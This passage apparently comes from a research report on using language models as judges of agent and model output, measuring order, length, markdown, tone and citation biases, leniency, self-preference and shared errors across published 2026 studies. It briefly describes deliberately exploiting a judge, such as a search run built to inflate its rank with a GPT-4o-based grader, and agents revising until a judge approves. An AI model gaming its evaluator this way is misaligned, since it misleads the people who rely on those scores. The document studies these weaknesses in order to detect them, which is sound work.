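In the Django example, a judge with access to the shared files could open version 4 of the database description and find that the script targets the wrong system. But it would do so only if something indicated that the description had changed, and nothing in the script or the tests does. S-Bus already records which version each agent read. A developer could add that record to the judge's prompt to show which file to open first.

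## Responses to wording, length and order instead of meaning

A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still base its verdict on something other than the output's meaning. Researchers call it a bias when a feature that should make no difference, such as which answer comes first, changes the verdict. They usually test for a bias by changing only that feature and checking whether the verdict changes.

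Judges also change some verdicts at random, so a raw count of changes overstates the bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, dealt with this by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting:

$$\text{excess} = \text{share changed by the edit} - \text{share changed by a plain repeat}$$

If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts when the answers swap places and 9% when it sees them again in the same order, only three percentage points are due to the order. Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the comparison can show which biases have faded. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

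### Order of presentation

To test for order effects, researchers show the judge the same two answers twice, swapping their positions the second time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reviews earlier work in which judges changed between 25% and 50% of their verdicts after a swap. Recent models do much better on ordinary questions. Lukassen and colleagues measured an excess of 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the two older judges, but at most 6 for any 2026 judge.

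Norman and colleagues carried out the largest audit so far, with 21 judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. They measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from one half. On MT-Bench, this difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1, so repeated runs would not have revealed the bias.

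This measure can also miss order effects. If a judge always picks the first answer on 20% of questions and always picks the second on another 20%, the two tendencies cancel out to a score of zero, even though order decided 40% of the questions. This may partly explain why MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.020 in the audit but changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). The second study also used different questions, from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often has some superficial appeal.

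Order matters more when the decision is difficult. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw. The judge had to pick the sounder plan from each of 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the smallest order effects in the audit (0.004), was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. If $o$ is the percentage of pairs it got right in exactly one order, then

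$$66 = 43 + \frac{o}{2}, \qquad o = 46$$

The judge's choice depended on the order of the plans for nearly half the pairs. Random guesses would also be inconsistent, but they would not favour either position. When models were right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original plan first. In one case, a judge wrote that leaving failed runs out of a calculation "raises a red flag", then praised the same decision when the plans were swapped.

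These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had already solved in both orders. Some labels are also doubtful, since the team estimates from human reviews of a sample that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs, so the problem is shrinking here too.

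Cheaper judges may bring back order bias. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, they cost about 37 times less per judgment than the 2026 language models, but all eight had an order bias, with an excess of up to 24 per 100. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the advantage of either position but doubles the cost. With an ordinary judge, the developer can choose to accept only verdicts that are the same in both orders and send the remaining pairs to a person.

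### Length

Early studies found that judges favoured longer answers more than people did. In the audit, Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that developers who use a standard pairwise prompt no longer need to make length bias the main focus of their checks.

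*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models in a different way and got very different results. The test used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The last column gives the share of verdicts for answers in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) minus the share for plain prose with the same content.

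| Judge | Length correlation in the audit | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two studies disagree on which judges favour length most. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found a length bias when it added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers. The bias was 0.547 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax's models. In the audit, MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest length correlation, at 0.0004. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that extra length was a bigger problem than order for judges that handle images as well as text.

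Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. The audit used natural answers, which differ in content as well as length. A correlation across all of them can be near zero if extra words raise a judge's scores for some answers and lower them for others. The audit also used a single prompt and switched off step-by-step reasoning in seven models that normally use it. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting.

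The audit's correlations are also surprisingly low, given that its judges matched 79–85% of the human votes that picked a winner and a later experiment in this section shows that surface features partly predict those votes. Formatting rather than length might account for this predictability, but the correlations are worth recalculating when the researchers release their raw verdicts. The controlled tests are better evidence of whether adding words can change a verdict. They suggest that length bias has become smaller in stronger models but hasn't disappeared.

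The preference for longer answers may have reversed in the newest models. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 judges switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Testers often pad only the worse answer, which hides a bias against padding because the judge still picks the better answer. Tests should therefore pad each answer in turn.

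It is also hard to lengthen a text without changing its meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to lengthen scientific sentences without changing their claims, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't support. For 67.4% of the first 46 sentences, most annotators thought one version claimed more than the other. This fell to 10.9% once a program filtered out such phrases. Some of what other studies report as length bias could therefore be a reasonable response to a changed claim.

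### Formatting, tone and confident detail

In Soumik's results in the table, every judge except Llama shows a stronger preference for markdown than for length. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The human sample is very small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of these judges favor markdown more than human readers do.

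Lukassen and colleagues also tested tone, using answers that a model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The 2026 judges reacted to the rewrites at least as strongly as the older ones. For a typical typed decision model, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the share of correct choices from 99% to 42%. But both answers in each pair reached the right solution and differed mainly in clarity, and an angry rewrite of a maths solution may well be less clear. Some rewrites changed the verdicts of almost all judges and others changed almost none, which also suggests that the rewrites altered more than tone. People would have to judge the same pairs to settle this.

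In technical work, a judge may prefer a flawed plan because it looks careful. Ebadian and colleagues read the explanations of judges that had picked the flawed experiment and found that these judges often treated extra detail, openness about a weakness, or common practice as signs of sound method. One judge noted that the captions in a plan leaked some information about the right answers, but still preferred that plan because it disclosed the leak, while the other plan left its procedure unspecified.

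People can also exploit a judge's preferences deliberately to obtain a better verdict than their work deserves.

### Stated authority

To test whether signs of authority sway a judge, researchers add one to an answer without changing the answer's content. The sign may be an invented citation, a claim that most people prefer that answer, or the name of a famous model as its author. Studies from 2024 found that invented references swayed both language models and people.

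Claims about an answer's popularity or author no longer affect the 2026 judges much. Lukassen and colleagues told judges either that 60–90% of people preferred the worse answer, or that a strong model had written the worse answer and a weak model had written the better one. Neither claim biased any of the five 2026 judges, although the claims still biased several typed decision models.

Citations still affect verdicts, but they now seem to count against an answer. The typical typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and 41% when the better answer had one. The same bias against citations caused both changes, so the rise to 81% doesn't reflect better judgment.

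A judge arguably should discount invented sources, and some of these citations were implausible. The bias would be more serious if it extended to real sources, and the grader in Farrow and colleagues' medical tests often mistook those for fabricated ones. A developer whose agents cite sources should include answers with real, recent citations in the test set.

### Leniency towards wrong answers

A lenient judge can make as many mistakes by accepting wrong answers as a strict judge makes by rejecting right ones. Early judges were often lenient, as GPT-4 was with maths answers and GPT-4o was with web agents.

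*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured leniency in ten recent models. Each judge received 600 very difficult questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and the verified correct answers, and decided whether each of Gemini's answers was right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 designs, combining each model with three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design fell below 92.7%.

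They defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. With the shortest prompt it was 81.3%, and with the longest, which included detailed instructions and examples, it was 52.4%. The prompts hardly changed accuracy. At 96.5% accuracy a judge makes 21 errors in 600, which would divide roughly as follows:

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Effect on the measured success rate |
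|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 17 | 4 | 2.2 points too high |
| Longest | 11 | 10 | 0.2 points too high |

With the longer prompt, the judge wrongly accepts about as many answers as it wrongly rejects, so the overall success rate is almost right even though it misjudges 21 answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts because prompt length barely affects accuracy. But when a judge decides whether work is ready for release, accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, so the longer prompt is probably the better choice.

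The choice of model mattered even more. On questions where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Gemini's leniency may partly reflect a bias towards related models, since another Gemini model had written the answers. Lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

The accuracy figures make the judges look somewhat better than they are. When at least 90% of the designs agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated that verdict as correct, and a person decided only the other 47 questions. All 60 designs agreed on 429 questions, so none could be marked wrong on those, even if they had all accepted the same wrong answer. The judges were also given the correct answer, and could be much more lenient without it.

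### Prompt and scale

Small differences in prompts made early studies of judges hard to compare. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries at once. Later studies used the ratings to validate model judges but changed the task. One used a scale from 1 to 3, another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a problem with speech, and a third asked which summary was more fluent without defining the word. When two such studies get different results, the difference could come from the models or from how the questions were asked.

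Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 older models with five kinds of prompt, mostly on detecting harmful content, and found that the most effective prompt depended heavily on the model. One person supplied all their labels, so small differences between combinations of model and prompt mean little. Peng and colleagues tested newer models and found that the effect of telling judges to be stricter also depended on the model.

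Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate about a thousand sentences for sentiment or toxicity. Ten to fifteen people had already rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The models used four scales and the same three levels of prompt detail, and the researchers converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale. On average, a judge design's mean score differed from the human mean by 0.11 points, but changing the scale alone could shift the judge's mean by up to 0.93 points.

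Most of the effect of changing the scale came from one toxicity scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Zero normally suggests "neutral", but on this scale it was the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. A judge that gave a harmless sentence 0 had in effect given it a 4 out of 7. Among the other scales, the choice of scale moved toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average. Longer prompts that explained what each number meant reduced the problem. A rubric should therefore describe each score in words and avoid numbers that already suggest a different meaning.

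The choice of prompt and scale can also change which judge seems best. Across the twelve combinations, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. A developer who compares judges with one prompt may therefore choose the model that happens to suit that prompt. Averaging the scores of three models reduced the deviation from the human ratings by over a third in both tasks.

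### Why a judge without these biases can still be invalid

All the tests so far, apart from those with planted flaws, make a change that shouldn't matter and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that never reads the output would pass them. Chen and colleagues therefore propose measuring two properties together. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on an output $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the same output after an edit. Then

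$$S = \Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(T(x)) \neq J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that change the correct verdict}$$

$S$ is called invariance and $R$ is called sensitivity, and a valid judge needs both to be high. A judge that returns "coherent" for everything has $J(T(x)) = J(x)$ for every edit, so $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. Such a judge would also have produced S-Bus's identical perfect scores for coherence. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Neither judge is useful, and averaging $S$ and $R$ gives 0.5 for both, so the average can't distinguish them.

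Chen and colleagues tested this on a specific question, which was whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose that a forecasting method gave promising but uncertain results in a trial in one river basin. The sentence in the first row is a fair summary, and each of the others changes one thing:

| Edit | Sentence | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The method may improve performance in this basin. | |
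| Word order | In this basin, the method may improve performance. | No |
| Wider scope | The method may improve performance in all basins. | Yes |
| Stronger commitment | The method improves performance in this basin. | Yes |

Accepting all four sentences raises a judge's $S$, because the verdict correctly stays the same after the change in word order, but lowers its $R$, because the verdict should have changed for the last two. The third sentence covers places nobody tested. The fourth covers only the original basin but drops "may", so it presents an uncertain result as settled.

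The study covered seven judges and four domains. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and the judges came from other families. People decided whether each edit changed the claim, because a model might make the same mistakes as the judges. Three annotators independently compared all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and agreed with one another 85% of the time. The test kept 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't.

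Each judge gave scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts using cutoffs. Because a judge can gain sensitivity by changing its verdict after any edit, they compared the judges at cutoffs where each had an invariance ($S$) of at least 0.90. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and sensitivity ($R$) was 0.319, meaning that the judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of the harmless edits and 32% of those that mattered. The judges were responding to meaning to some extent, but they missed about two thirds of the edits that changed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an $R$ of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, with 0.093.

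The judges detected edits that widened a claim's scope more often (38.3%) than edits that strengthened its commitment (26.2%). All seven showed a difference in this direction, though for one it was only 0.3 percentage points. They detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". Judges may miss a deleted hedge because the edit leaves no suspicious word in the text. One type of commitment edit, removing the conditions of an experiment, was detected 37.9% of the time, more often than edits that widened the population (29.9%), which count as wider scope.

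### How far the result extends

These numbers don't establish how sensitive judges are in general, because the seven models were mostly small or inexpensive and the edits were deliberately slight. A judge may also have lowered its score a little without crossing the cutoff. The invariance figure covers only changes of format, register and word order. The researchers excluded both kinds of edit that added length because the annotators couldn't agree on whether they changed the claim.

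Stronger judges have a similar weakness, at least on difficult material. In *Tampered ML*, the planted flaw typically changed only 2% of the text. Ebadian and colleagues had judges score each plan separately, which removes any effect of order. Claude Opus 5 scored the sound plan higher than the flawed one 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Every judge did 4 to 19 points worse this way than when it saw the two plans side by side. Developers usually have only one version of an agent's output, so the lower figures are closer to what they should expect.

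Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the sound plan more often when the prompt said that one of the two plans contained a flaw, and more often still when it named the type of flaw. Both models could therefore recognise many flaws that they hadn't looked for or had treated as unimportant. Removing an order or length bias wouldn't have this effect. Chen and colleagues expect that taking the majority of several verdicts would also raise $S$ without raising $R$, but they haven't tested this.

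Their test concerns overclaiming in scientific text, and doesn't show how well a judge recognises incoherence between agents. Planting a mismatched database description in Khan's Django example would measure only $R$. A comparable test would also measure $S$ by rewording a matching description without changing the database. People would need to confirm how each edit should affect the verdict, as they did for the scientific sentences. This is especially important for edits to plans and review notes, where the consequences are less obvious.

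### Surface features in the sets used to check judges

A judge's low sensitivity can go unnoticed if the labels used to check the judge can be predicted from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a public dataset marks as better, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The programs used only features such as length, counts of punctuation and digits, and short sequences of characters. They were not given the question and could not determine whether an answer was correct.

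| Dataset | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper reports this range of 55–67% for five public datasets, but the figures come from only four because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers instead of pairs.

The highest figure is for MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues' human experts agreed with one another on 81% of votes. A program that can't understand the answers reaches 67%, which leaves about 14 points where understanding could make a visible difference. The two studies selected votes differently, so the comparison is rough. A judge could therefore reach a respectable level of agreement on this set while missing much of what the answers mean. This doesn't show that judges or voters rely on surface features, since better answers may really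 be longer or better organised.

After a simple correction, length can still be a clue to the right answer. RewardBench limits the length of the preferred answers so that a judge can't score well by choosing the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that always picking the shorter answer was then right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench does better because it presents each pair in three styles, which makes style a weak clue to which answer is right.

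A developer with a private set of human labels can check how often people chose the longer or more heavily formatted output. If they usually did, a judge's agreement with those labels is weak evidence that it responds to the outputs' meaning. The developer could then add pairs that have similar length and formatting but differ in one important fact, such as which database a migration script is written for.

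## When the judge and the judged system share a model

Suppose an agent rewrites Khan's migration script for SQLite but leaves one column with the type SERIAL. PostgreSQL fills such a column with consecutive numbers, while SQLite accepts the type without an error and leaves the column empty. If the agent's model misses this difference, a judge that runs on the same model will probably miss it too and pass the script.

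Shared errors like this do more damage than errors that affect every system equally. Let $a$ be the share of a system's outputs that are correct, and $f$ the share of its wrong outputs that the judge accepts. If the judge never rejects a correct output, the system's score is

$$\text{score} = a + f(1-a)$$

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong outputs ($f = 0.2$), two systems that are each right 70% of the time both score 76%. Both scores are too high, but the comparison is still fair. If the judge shares a model with one system and accepts half of that system's errors, that system scores 85%. Its nine-point lead comes entirely from the judge, and a larger test set would make the lead look more certain without removing it.

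A judge can make the same errors as the system it judges because they are the same model or belong to the same family, because the developer trained the system on the judge's outputs, or because different companies trained the two models on similar data.

### A judge that also ranks search results

The clearest demonstration comes from document retrieval, where researchers added the same judge to dozens of systems and compared its scores with human ones. In 2024, TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, asked teams to return a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. UMBRELA, a judge that prompts GPT-4o, graded how relevant each passage was to its query, and human assessors graded passages for 27 of the queries.

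The measure of a ranked list is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a system for putting the best passages first. In a common form, with $g_i$ as the grade of the passage in position $i$,

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

A passage's grade counts in full if the passage is ranked first, 63% if second and half if third. Suppose the judge grades three passages 3, 2 and 0, while people grade the same passages 0, 3 and 2. A system that ranks the passages by the judge's grades gets a perfect 1 if the judge's grades are also used to score the ranking, but 0.68 if the human grades are used.

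Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, did this to real systems, using the 60 best of the 75 submitted runs. They re-sorted each list by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's grades and the human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which looks nearly perfect, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human grades.

The order of the systems changed too. A pair of systems is discordant if the judge and the human assessors disagree about which is better. Ignoring ties, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, depends only on the share $d$ of discordant pairs:

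$$\tau = 1 - 2d$$

Sixty systems form 1,770 pairs. About 8% were discordant for the original lists and 18% after re-ranking, an increase from roughly 140 pairs to 320. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, report the same experiment and break down the correlations further:

| Systems compared | Tau, original lists | Tau, lists re-ranked with UMBRELA |
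|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-ranked systems, tau was −0.40, which means UMBRELA reversed the order of seven of the ten pairs. Five systems are too few to conclude much from.

Re-ranking with UMBRELA also improved the systems' scores when humans graded the results. A developer therefore has good reason to build the judge into a search system, but can't then use the judge to evaluate that system.

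Circularity may not explain the whole effect. Sorting every list by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and differences of a few hundredths on 27 queries are partly chance. Some extra disagreement would probably appear if every system adopted any good re-ranker, and repeating the experiment with an unrelated one would measure how much. The table also shows that UMBRELA was unreliable among the top 20 even before re-ranking.

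### The dispute over replacing human assessors

Clarke and Dietz were replying to Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, who had compared UMBRELA's grades with human grades and with two procedures that combined them. Across all 75 runs, UMBRELA's ranking correlated with the human ranking at a tau of 0.89, and involving people in UMBRELA's process didn't raise the correlation. Upadhyay's group concluded, in a passage that Clarke and Dietz quote, that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness".

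This was a reasonable reading of the data. The queries were new, so GPT-4o couldn't have learned the human grades in training, and few of the submitted systems contained a judge. For separating good search systems from poor ones, the correlation is high and the saving is large.

Clarke and Dietz object that the 15 weakest runs made the correlation look better, since any judge can tell that they are weak. They also had direct evidence of what happens when a system contains a judge, from a run that Clarke's team had submitted to exploit one. To build it, the team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them, then compare the best ones in pairs. UMBRELA ranked this run 5th, but the human assessors ranked it 28th. The team's prompt was different from UMBRELA's, so sharing GPT-4o seems to have been enough to inflate the run's rank.

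A second run from the same team re-ranked the organisers' baseline using a model's relevance grades. Re-ranking moved the baseline from 9th to 4th place in the human ranking and from 7th to 3rd in UMBRELA's, so this time the improvement was real. A developer who saw only UMBRELA's ranking couldn't have known which of the two runs people would find better.

The disagreement predates UMBRELA. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) obtained a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 but still argued for keeping human assessors, partly because models would end up evaluating other models. Ian Soboroff, one of Upadhyay's co-authors, also opposes prompting a model to generate the answer key. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2025), he argues that the model then becomes "a ceiling on performance". A system gets no credit for finding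 a relevant passage that the model wrongly rejected.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that model judgments produced unfair rankings of the best systems and often showed statistically significant differences that human judgments didn't support. The evidence supports Upadhyay and colleagues on comparing a wide range of systems that don't contain the judge, but it supports their critics on choosing between the best systems, which is usually what a developer or researcher wants.

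The problem also arises when developers use a judge to send an agent's drafts back for revision. An agent that keeps revising until a judge approves will score well if the same judge grades the final version. Some revisions will have improved the work, but it's impossible to tell from the score how many did.

### Separating self-preference from real quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of models in its family, higher than their quality warrants. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that a model's preference for its own text in pairwise comparisons correlated with its ability to recognise that text, according to Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026). Their paper, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the question to rubrics.

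A judge may score its own output highly because the output is good, so a high score alone doesn't establish self-preference. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight re-rankers, models that reorder search results, to judge search systems built from the same eight models. Each judge tended to rank its own system first and systems built from models in the same family next. The first place is almost automatic, because a re-ranker sorts passages by the same score it uses as a judge, when it calls a passage relevant if the score is above a cutoff. The high places for same-family systems look more like bias, but the two RankLLaMA models, which ranked each other second, at least partly deserved theirs, since both also came at or near the top by human grades on three test sets.

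Pombal and colleagues deal with this by looking only at failures. They chose tasks where a program can decide whether an output meets a criterion, such as an instruction not to use commas. For every criterion that a model's output had really failed, they checked whether the judge passed it anyway. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of model $G$'s failed criteria that judge $J$ wrongly passes, and let $S_J$ be the set of models outside the judge's family. Their measure is

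$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over } G \in S_J}$$

A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1, however lenient it is. A ratio of 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to accept a failed output as correct when it comes from the judge's own model than when it comes from an unrelated one.

The study covered 12 models from five families. IFEval tests simple instructions, while LiveCodeBench tests code, with each hidden unit test as a criterion. HealthBench has no program that can decide its medical criteria, so the majority verdict of five models served as the standard. The largest or strongest models had these ratios:

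| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Objective criteria don't prevent self-preference, but its size varies widely. On IFEval, only two of the 12 judges had self-preference ratios reliably above 1. Llama 4 Maverick judged its own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers.

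GPT-5's ratio of 20 may overstate its self-preference. It was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably accepted few failures by unrelated models, which makes the ratio's denominator small. Stronger models also tend to make subtler errors, which are harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the outputs by how often the 12 judges had graded them correctly and calculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio in the hardest group was 1.13, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.84, so the difficulty of the outputs could account for all of its apparent self-preference in that group.

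Another HealthBench check compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only criteria that both had failed. As judge, GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to wrongly pass its own output as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The checks suggest that difficulty explains much of the largest ratios, but that some self-preference is real. In the overall HealthBench scores, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than the five-model standard supported, after allowing for its general leniency. A gap of that size could easily decide which of two leading models ranks first.

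Some kinds of rubric seem more vulnerable to self-preference than others. It was stronger on criteria that describe a fault, and on subjects such as communication and emergency referrals, than on whether an answer followed instructions. Pairwise comparison produced more self-preference than rubrics did. More reasoning didn't reduce it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was turned up from the default on IFEval, its accuracy improved, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

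The prompts in this study never gave the author's name, so hiding it wouldn't solve the problem. Nine judges with downloadable weights also guessed whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't.

Switching to another model from the same family does not reliably fix the problem either. GPT-oss-120B was about nine times as likely to accept failed code from GPT-5 as from an unrelated model, a higher ratio than for its own code. It can't have been recognising its own writing, because GPT-5 wrote the code. The two OpenAI models may share misconceptions about programming, or GPT-5's errors may be harder to find.

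### Training on the judge's outputs

Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a smaller one, which can then pick up the strong model's tendencies even if the two belong to different families. If the strong model later grades the smaller one, it is partly grading the results of its own training examples. Li, Sun and colleagues named this preference leakage in a 2025 paper. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary of the finding, judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated.

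Influence through training is harder to detect than a shared model name. A developer may know that the agent and the judge use models from different companies, but not that the agent's model was trained on outputs from the judge's model. The judge can also influence the agent's model through grades instead of text, if those grades determine which examples the model learns from.

A developer who trains a system can at least record which models wrote or selected the training data and keep those models out of the evaluation, but someone who buys access to a finished model usually can't find out which models were used. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, and that there is no settled way to measure how closely.

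### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

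Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones. In the first dataset, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree an estimated 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate rises to about 74%. Sharing a company adds only about 2 percentage points. In the second dataset, however, sharing a base architecture mattered more than accuracy. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

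These figures may overstate how much the models' misconceptions overlap. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independently trained models would agree more than random guessers. The answer key may also contain mistakes. Two models that both give the right answer where the key is wrong would count as sharing an error. This would affect accurate models most.

Kim and colleagues then used each judge's own answers as the answer key for the other models. The judge marks a model right whenever the two agree, so

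$$\text{measured} - \text{true accuracy} = \Pr(\text{same wrong answer}) - \Pr(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

For example, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own might be right on 80% of questions, while the model it grades is right on 60%. If both are wrong on 15%, the judge rejects the model's correct answers on the 5% of questions where only the model is right. If a third of their joint errors match, the judge also accepts wrong answers on 5% of questions, so the model's score is accurate. If 60% match, the judge accepts wrong answers on 9%, and the score is 4 points too high.

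A judge usually underrates a model that is more accurate than itself. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the questions, the model is right on 90%, and they give the same wrong answer on 5%. They can both be right on at most 80%, so their answers match on at most 85%, and that is the highest accuracy the judge can report for the model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate ones. These errors give a way to measure the ceiling that Soboroff described.

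Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges in a more ordinary role. Nine judges decided whether written answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing a reference answer. The same 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and showed how similar their answers were to each judge's. The measure of similarity has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

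$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement between two models, calculated from the probabilities they give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. It therefore rated the smaller Qwen model higher, even though that model got only 41% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 51% for the Llama model.

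All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. Those models may also be more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were generally weaker for the larger judges. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control for accuracy in written answers, and all these judges are now old. But the result extends the problem beyond model families, because a judge can favour another company's system that makes the same mistakes.

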